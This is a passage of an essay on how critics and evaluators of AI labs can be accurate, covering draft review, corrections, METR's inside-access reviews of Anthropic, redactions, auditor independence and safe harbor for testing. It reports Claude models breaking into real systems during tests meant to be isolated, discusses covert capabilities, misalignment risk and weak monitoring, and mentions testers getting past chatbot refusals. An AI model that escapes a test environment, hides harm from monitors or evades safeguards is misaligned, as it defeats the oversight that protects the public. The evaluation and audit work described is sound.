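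The Institute could keep the grades secret and still let companies check its facts by sending each company the evidence about itself a week before the experts see it. A company could then point out, for example, that a policy had changed, without knowing how much the change would affect its grade.

### The case for showing a draft

Most critics don't run an index, so their main decision is whether to show the company a post before publishing it. Jeff Kaufman argued in *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023) that they usually should. He was writing about criticism of organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He pointed out that outsiders often lack important details. If a critique surprises an organization, its staff must either drop other work to reply, perhaps over a weekend, or reply later, when many readers have already lowered their opinion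 and won't come back to read the response.

Kaufman suggests giving the organization a week's notice and telling it the planned publication date. A critic can wait a little longer if a key person is away, but may refuse if the organization keeps asking for more time. The critic need not change anything, and can offer to discuss objections in the comments after publication. Kaufman makes exceptions for urgent matters, for critics who fear retaliation, and for people who have had a bad experience with the organization and want nothing more to do with it.

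His example is a critique of an estimate by the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, of how far the benefits of therapy spread through a household. The critic shared the post with the institute in advance, and the institute published a detailed reply alongside it, so readers could weigh the two together.

Journalists follow a related convention, the right of reply. In its code, the Society of Professional Journalists tells American reporters to seek out the people they write about and let them answer criticism or allegations of wrongdoing. Britain's broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, normally requires broadcasters to do the same. Reporters usually describe the allegations and ask for comment, and many newsrooms discourage sharing the draft itself.

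Garrison Lovely questioned Anthropic before he published, but if he had also sent his exact sentence about ASL-4, someone might have noticed that it needed qualifying. A spokesperson can give a general answer to a general question without consulting anybody who knows the policy well.

Kaufman wrote that surprise is a tactical advantage, but that people within the movement share the same goals and aren't trying to win a fight. This reason is weaker when the subject is a large AI company, because a critic who wants OpenAI to delay a profitable model may well be in a fight. OpenAI also has a press office, so a surprise is less of a hardship for it than for a small charity. But Kaufman's point about missing details applies even more strongly to labs, since they keep so much of their work private.

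### The case against

Delay is the most obvious drawback. A week hardly matters for an essay about a company's history, but it matters a great deal when legislators will vote within days. Companies can also ask for one extension after another. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who broadly favored advance notice warned that long delays can amount to a silent veto.

Kaufman concedes that the norm probably keeps "a few good posts" from being published. He wrote his own essay in one sitting and wasn't sure he could always finish a post if he had to wait a week. A commenter on LessWrong thought that people who felt harmed by an organization might say nothing if they had to contact it first. The commenter had once finished a university assignment but couldn't bring themselves to hand it in because they felt so disliked by their professors. A member of the team that runs LessWrong said that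 nobody needed to check with them before criticizing their work.

The burden also grows with the number of organizations in a post. Elizabeth, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, worried that organizations would take up a lot of time and wouldn't comment until a post was nearly finished. She used a post that mentioned many organizations to find out, which meant writing to 12 email addresses. A critic comparing nine AI companies would face a similar amount of correspondence.

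When a critic sends a lab a draft for comment, the lab can use the time before publication to apply pressure. A critic who has friends at the lab, or hopes to work there one day, may find it hard to refuse a polite request to soften a paragraph. Lawyers are more intimidating. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and Nathan Calvin of Encode. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, and Calvin called the subpoena intimidation. Neither subpoena was a response to a draft, but critics who know about them may hesitate before giving a lab's lawyers a week's notice. Asking for comment can also protect a critic, since English courts have treated it as a sign of responsible journalism in libel cases.

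A company that sees a critique before publication can also prepare its own version of events. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru shared the results of their first audit of face analysis software with the companies before publishing it. IBM responded with an error rate for an improved system that was far lower than the rate a follow-up audit measured. Early notice may have helped IBM start fixing the problem sooner, but it also gave the company time to produce a reassuring number that outsiders couldn't immediately check.

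Whether review is worthwhile depends partly on how many critics it puts off. Suppose that 15 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error, that companies would catch two-thirds of these, and that having to send a draft makes 10 of the 100 writers give up. (These numbers are invented.) If the writers who give up are no more error-prone than the rest, the results are:

| | Sound from the start | Corrected before publication | Published with a serious error | Never published |
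|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 85 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Review | 76.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 10 |

Review prevents about ten flawed critiques and loses between eight and nine sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily readers could fix the errors after publication. Samin retracted his post soon after someone corrected him, so review would have helped less there than with a mistake that spreads for years, as Strubell's did. The writers who give up may also be those who risk the most by publishing, such as former employees, who often know things nobody else can report.

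In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights refused to require newspapers to warn people before exposing their private lives, partly because such a duty might deter legitimate reporting. Max Mosley, a former head of motor racing's governing body, had argued for the requirement. The same compromise seems to suit criticism of labs, with advance notice normal but not required.

A critic can also get much of the benefit of sharing a full draft by sending the company only the factual claims, word for word, with their sources and a deadline. Leaving out the conclusions and the title gives the company less to argue about and makes it harder to prepare a campaign against the critique. A policy expert can check ten sentences much faster than a long essay.

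### Checks that need no help from the company

Critics of AI companies can prevent many errors on their own. The simplest precaution is to cite the version of a document by its date. Anthropic's policy has nine versions, so readers can't tell which one a critic means without a date such as May 14, 2025. Web pages change too, so it helps to save a copy. The Future of Life Institute used a public leaderboard to choose which companies to grade, and linked to an archived copy from April 11, 2026, which readers can still consult after the rankings change.

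Exact quotation matters most where the wording is in dispute. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on one row of a table, so a careful critic would quote OpenAI's safeguard requirement together with the neighboring column about long-range autonomy. Readers could then see the condition OpenAI relied on and judge whether it applied. Critics also need to check that any text in quotation marks is a real quotation, since Samin had to withdraw one that was not.

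A quick plausibility check can catch numerical errors before publication. Karen Hao could have caught the thousandfold error in her book by working out how little water per day her figures implied for each resident.

Critics should also mark how sure they are. Zach Stein-Perlman used "probably" in his summary of OpenAI's framework, so readers could see there was some doubt about a rule that OpenAI called ambiguous ten months later. Hedging every sentence would be useless, though, because readers couldn't tell which doubts were real.

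The best supported claim should come first. Many readers stop early, and a company looking for an easy reply will pick the weakest claim among the prominent ones. Lovely's strongest evidence was a line in Anthropic's own changelog. An article built around it could have opened like this:

> On March 31, 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define its tests for the next safety level in advance. It recorded the decision in the policy's changelog but left it off the web page that summarizes changes. The May 14 policy describes capabilities that would require ASL-4 safeguards, but it does not appear to contain the "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic promised in 2023.

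Evan Hubinger, who replied about thresholds, would have had nothing to correct here. Anthropic could still have defended the decision, and readers would then have discussed the decision itself.

### Correcting a mistake in public

A good correction gives the date, the old claim and the new one, and tells readers whether the conclusion survives. For the inconsistent grade in the safety index, it could read:

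> Correction, August 3: The text gave OpenAI's overall grade as C+. The correct grade is C, as the table shows. The ranking of the companies does not change. OpenAI's grade has fallen from C+ in the winter edition.

The last two sentences are the most useful. Without them, a reader who relied on the ranking might discard it for no reason, and one who had written that OpenAI's grade was steady might not realize that this was now wrong.

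Even when a silent edit makes the text accurate, people who quoted the old version look careless or dishonest, and the company can't tell whether the critic has accepted its point. Copies on other sites also need correcting.

Critics can also correct too much, as Samin did when he withdrew his accurate points along with the mistake. But those points alone couldn't support his broader conclusion that nobody could trust Anthropic's commitments when money was at stake. A critic in his position should say that the conclusion is unsupported, even if the rest of the post is accurate.

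### Is criticism of labs under-rewarded?

All this takes time, and most critics aren't paid for it. In 2024 a writer on LessWrong called criticism of labs an "under-incentivized public good". People benefit from a public good whether or not they helped provide it, so too few volunteer. If a critic exposes a company's broken promise, everyone who relies on the company learns about it, even though only the critic did the work.

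The writer thought critics risked a lot. Many people who want to work on AI safety hope for a job at a lab, and believe that being known for criticizing labs would rule it out. The writer concluded that the strongest criticism comes from people who have already given up on working there. Labs and one large foundation, which the writer considered friendly to labs' interests, also controlled much of the field's money. Groups that criticized labs came to be seen as "not serious" or "untrustworthy". The writer accepted that some doubts about these groups were genuine, but suspected that people exaggerated them when a group was openly critical.

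Stein-Perlman, whom the writer had praised as one of the critics, agreed that people often keep quiet because they fear the consequences for themselves or their organizations. But he preferred to call the work evaluation rather than criticism. He thought it was often useful to notice what labs did well, that evaluation often needed to be "quite truth-tracking", and that criticism "isn't obviously good by default". He was also less pessimistic about how the work was received, because senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about AI Lab Watch, though he realized he was more likely to hear from those who liked it.

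The writer accepted the goal of accuracy but worried that people who aim only to be objective can forget how much jobs and status tilt the discussion in the labs' favor. The writer also suggested a less flattering reason for the good reviews, which was that AI Lab Watch didn't really threaten the labs, especially Anthropic, which ranked first. Detailed scores might be more welcome than an argument that a lab's whole approach is wrong.

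The two positions are compatible. The writer was mostly talking about how much criticism there is and Stein-Perlman about how good it is, and a field can have too little criticism while too much of what it has is inaccurate. The harder problem is that demanding more accuracy makes each critique take more work, so fewer get written. Harsh treatment of errors could also make the average critique less accurate, because conscientious people who fear a public mistake may stay silent while careless people still post.

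### How much accuracy to ask of an unpaid critic

The 2025 transparency index took its team a year. A blogger can't match that, and it would be unreasonable to ignore every critic who doesn't try. One of the companies that declined to take part told the team that it, too, lacked the time to prepare a report.

But a critic's lack of money doesn't make a false accusation less harmful, or a mistaken reader better informed. It makes more sense to ask who could have found the error cheaply:

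| Kind of error | Who could find it cheaply | What to expect of an unpaid critic |
|---|---|---|
| Misquotation or outdated policy | The critic | Check the source before publishing |
| Impossible number | The critic | Do the arithmetic |
| Disputed reading of an unclear rule | The company, if it kept records | Quote the rule, mention the other reading, and ask if time allows |
| Wrong assumption about private facts | Only the company | State the assumption and correct it when the company supplies the facts |
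| Wrong guess about a motive | The people involved, if they are candid | Call it a guess, or leave it out |

Samin was at fault by this standard because he could have read the policy. Strubell stated her assumptions and only Google had the missing data, so she was not at fault.

Critics should also check more serious charges more thoroughly. To say "This system card doesn't mention outside testing," a critic needs to read one document carefully. Saying "The company lied about testing" could damage particular people, so the critic should have evidence of what they knew, whether or not anyone is paying for the work. A critic without that evidence can still publish the narrower claim and ask the company to explain.

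Basic checking is also getting easier. The agent in the transparency index ran on a 2025 model, and a blogger can now ask a much stronger one to find every passage in a policy that conflicts with a draft. The critic still has to read those passages, as Wan's team did, but that takes an afternoon at most. Critics who don't want a company to see a serious accusation yet shouldn't run the draft through that company's own model.

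Companies can further reduce the burden on critics. Kaufman asks organizations to thank critics who share drafts and not to push them for changes or extra time. A lab could also name someone to check factual claims within a few days and reply by quoting each incorrect sentence, with a correction and a source. This would cost a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars very little. A lab that had ignored a request to check a draft could hardly blame an unpaid critic for an error it could have corrected.

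## Does inside access make outside scrutiny more credible?

Critics make many mistakes about labs because they can't see inside them, so letting them in should prevent some. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined Anthropic's safety claims with the company's help several times since 2025. It has found things that no one without inside access could have found. But Anthropic decides what METR sees, it could have vetoed some of the reviews, and it removed most of the key evidence from an assessment based on unusually deep access.

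### Mistakes that only access could reveal

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," the company wrote in its Risk Report. The system card added that five participants had first answered differently, and that Anthropic had gone back to them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

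An outsider could have objected to the follow-up but would have had to accept the final count. METR received the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, so the accurate result was fifteen people who put the chance below 50% and one who didn't answer.

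METR expected the company to correct an error in Anthropic's report, and published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed the correction. METR (2026) recommends the original review to readers. Publishing both lets readers see what Anthropic got wrong and what it agreed to fix.

The miscounted answer was a peripheral error, but access also let METR find a more serious problem. The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45% chance and one who saw a 1% chance would have chosen the same answer. Even if every employee had chosen it, the risk could have been substantial. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%. It also noticed that the survey's title and opening line said the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, which might have made employees somewhat more likely to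 give answers that ruled that level out.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but for reasons outside Anthropic's original report. These included METR's own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

Companies sometimes find their own mistakes while preparing evidence for outside reviewers. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set the scan had missed, which contained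 a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR deserves some credit for the discovery, even though Anthropic's own staff made it.

Access could also settle some factual disputes, such as what OpenAI meant by its misalignment rule. But it couldn't settle how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on the public, because that isn't a fact about the company.

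### METR's review of the misalignment claim

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests but maintained that its arguments probably still supported the old rating.

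Those arguments have three layers. First, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Second, it thought the models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about, citing its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it had trained these models, and its tests of their behavior. Third, it argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. Any one layer might be enough to keep the risk low, so a reader can reject most of the arguments and still accept the conclusion.

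For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and couldn't inspect the systems it described. They called their review "relatively lightweight". According to The Next Web, Anthropic had given much wider access to an instance of its own model, Mythos 5, which could read internal Slack channels, documents and code for a review that Anthropic included in the report.

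The METR reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

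This is a substantial disagreement because it affects what to expect from later models. If a model is safe because of good training, the next one may be too, but if it is safe because it can't do much damage, that reason gets weaker with every improvement in capability. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic listed the possibility that covert capabilities were stronger than it believed and might change suddenly as models grew. METR's agreement therefore applied to July's models and gives little reassurance about their successors.

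The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Employees often tell critics the opposite, that things would look better from the inside. An outsider who trusted the public account would have erred in Anthropic's favor, and nobody at the company would have had much reason to correct the error. The public still can't see the examples, so it has to rely on METR's judgment of what they imply.

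Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication. To its credit, it redacted nothing, though the review is unflattering. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, including clearer wording, but changed none of its conclusions. Still, a reader who sees only published reviews can't know how a veto affects what evaluators are willing to write. During the spring review, at least, Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the work was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous.

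Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly to the substance of the October review. Mowshowitz summarized METR's position in a heading: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low." A company could accurately quote only the second half of that heading, and a critic only the first. Saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic leaves out most of what METR learned.

### Deeper access, more redactions

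In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in Japan's *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, reports that they also got company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This arrangement gave METR more independence than the terms of the review described above, which METR had agreed to before the announcement.

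However, Anthropic kept the right to redact material from METR's next assessment, and used it. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, with access to a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot see much of the basis for METR's view.

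| Review of Anthropic | What METR saw | Anthropic's control | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, spring 2026 | Survey questions, monitoring results and other unpublished material | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | A private Risk Report and extensive other data | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

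The pattern makes sense because a reviewer who sees how a company does its research can give away far more secrets than one who sees only a report. According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason was to keep trade secrets from helping rival developers move faster. That reason is self-serving, since Anthropic also wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but people worried about the pace of AI may still find it persuasive.

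METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on missing evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. A second opinion would be most useful in such cases, but no one outside the two organizations can offer one.

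Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, scientists elsewhere can judge who does good work, and companies will find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. She conceded that redactions are sometimes necessary. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

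Her argument also applies to factual errors. Anyone could check Garrison Lovely's sentence about ASL-4 against the policy, and several people did. If METR misread a confidential chart, only METR or Anthropic could notice, and Anthropic would have more reason to object if the mistake made it look bad. Access makes factual errors less likely but harder for the public to catch.

An outside reviewer can check a company's redactions without the redacted text becoming public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report, including five passages it withheld from the public. The practice goes back to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. Readers then know that someone outside the company has seen the withheld text, although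 they must trust that person's opinion of it.

Sharing secrets with evaluators also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for publicly available models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near misses. An evaluator that holds several labs' secrets would be an even more attractive target.

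### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges, one of the critics of the transparency index, thinks the comparison is badly wrong. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

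METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges praises this candor but points out that the rules for accountants are much stricter. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly with AI labs to criticize them. Its staff found the miscounted survey answer, called the misalignment case far from adequate, and questioned whether Anthropic was right about its own threshold. But METR agreed in all three reviews that the overall risk was low or very low. An independent evaluator would agree if the risk really was low, but so would an evaluator willing to criticize everything except the conclusion. We can't tell from its reviews which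 kind METR is until it examines a model that is clearly too dangerous.

Gyges's complaint about authority would hold even if every METR finding were correct. METR can tell the public that monitoring is weak, but it can't make Anthropic improve the monitoring or delay a model. In that respect it is more like a well-informed critic than a bank supervisor. Such a critic is still valuable, as long as nobody treats its involvement as proof that an outsider has authority over the company.

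METR also works with other labs. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. An evaluator that works with several labs can compare them and depends less on any one of them for its work, but it also has several relationships to protect.

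### Testing without an invitation

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, instead tested four chatbots covertly and got past refusals. The results became public in November 2026. Covert testers use the product as a customer would, and the company can't choose the questions, prepare a special version or edit the findings. But the testers can't see what happens on the company's side, such as whether its monitoring flagged their accounts.

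A company may describe such a result by saying that testers "circumvented" its safeguards, while a critic may say that the safeguards "failed". Suppose Halden's model Tern refuses a dangerous request nine times, then answers on the tenth after the tester changes approach. Both descriptions fit, but "circumvented" emphasizes the tester's effort and "failed" the safeguard's purpose.

The choice between them depends on what the safeguard was supposed to withstand. Halden kept its word if it said that Tern would turn away casual requests, but not if it said that Tern would stop a determined person. The reply "they had to circumvent our safeguards" doesn't identify an error in the test, though it may sound as if it does. A critic who writes "the safeguards failed" should say how many attempts it took, how much skill the tester needed, and whether the answer would have been of real use to someone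 dangerous.

Students and bloggers who test AI models face more legal risk from companies than a government office does. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that the terms of service labs use against misuse also deter honest testers, who risk losing their accounts or being sued. The paper calls on labs to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for it. It describes labs' own programs for approved researchers as inadequate, because a company that picks its testers can pick sympathetic ones.

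US law offers partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It is also about security flaws, so someone who tests whether a chatbot gives harmful advice can't be sure of qualifying.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for legal protection for good-faith testing, on condition that auditors follow established best practices. The condition would stop people caught misusing a model from claiming they were doing research. It could also exclude many of the unpaid critics who now find problems, unless the practices are simple enough for one person to follow. Testers without protection have a reason to leave out details that might get them into trouble,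 which makes their claims harder to check and easier to dismiss.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* mainly proposes replacing improvised arrangements like METR's with something closer to a profession. Brundage and his coauthors define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its practices against relevant standards, using secure access to private information. They distinguish four AI Assurance Levels according to how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

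In January 2026 the best existing practice reached only the first level. The proposal recommends that the most advanced developers reach the second soon, which would mean more private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and attention to the whole organization. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. METR's October review relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written, so METR could test the company's reasoning much better than its facts. The access Anthropic has since granted should make it easier to test both.

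Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to see training processes, records of decisions and how computing power is allocated, and to interview staff. A few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies should have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over the conclusions. The general veto that Anthropic held over METR's earlier reviews wouldn't meet that standard, although Anthropic never used it to block a review. METR had said in the spring that it wanted to replace the veto with a right to make redactions only.

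The proposal calls for auditors to disclose financial relationships and for people to wait before moving between auditing and industry, to protect auditors' independence. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. These measures would not address the friendships and shared offices that worry Gyges, which are hard to regulate in a field where so many experts know each other. Some contributors to the proposal work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully and to consider its suggestion of a separate body to audit the auditors.

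Two of the recommendations would have helped in the cases above. The first is that an audit's conclusions should lapse when their assumptions stop being true. METR's view that Anthropic's models were too limited to cause a catastrophe would expire when the company built a considerably more capable one. The second is that boards, executives and sometimes regulators should receive the full report even if the public gets a redacted one. Directors would then read an outsider's criticism directly instead of relying on a briefing from the staff whose work it concerned.

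### More accuracy, or only more trust?

The best evidence on what audits do comes from fields older than AI. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Michael Minnis, 2011) compared private American companies that had their accounts audited with others that did not. Lenders charged the audited companies lower interest and gave more weight to their figures. The audited accounts also predicted future cash flows better, so the extra trust seems to have had some basis. But these companies had chosen to be audited, and well-run companies may be more willing to let an auditor in.

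Inside access did not guarantee accurate reports in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there and checked the auditors' results by measuring again. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

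The researchers then changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers tested these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

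The auditors in both groups had physical access to the factories, but the groups differed in who chose the auditors, who paid them, and whether anyone checked their work. Auditors who had access but no safeguards on their selection, pay, and work wrote official-looking reports that were badly wrong.

Readers who can't tell a strict auditor from a lenient one may trust both equally, though the strict auditor's approval is stronger evidence that a claim is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all labs' safety claims are sound, and that a strict auditor approves 90% of the sound claims and 20% of the unsound ones. A claim that this auditor approves has an 82% chance of being sound (0.45 / 0.55). If a lenient auditor approves 90% of the sound claims and 80% of the unsound ones, that auditor's approval raises the chance only from 50% to 53% (0.45 / 0.85).

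METR's reviews contain specific corrections as well as approval, which shows that access has helped reviewers be accurate to some extent. Duflo and her coauthors checked pollution reports by sending in a second team and comparing the answers, but nobody has yet done this for AI audits. A lab could allow it by letting another evaluator, whom it had neither chosen nor paid, examine the same confidential evidence under the same restrictions. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would learn whether the two evaluators had reached the same conclusion.
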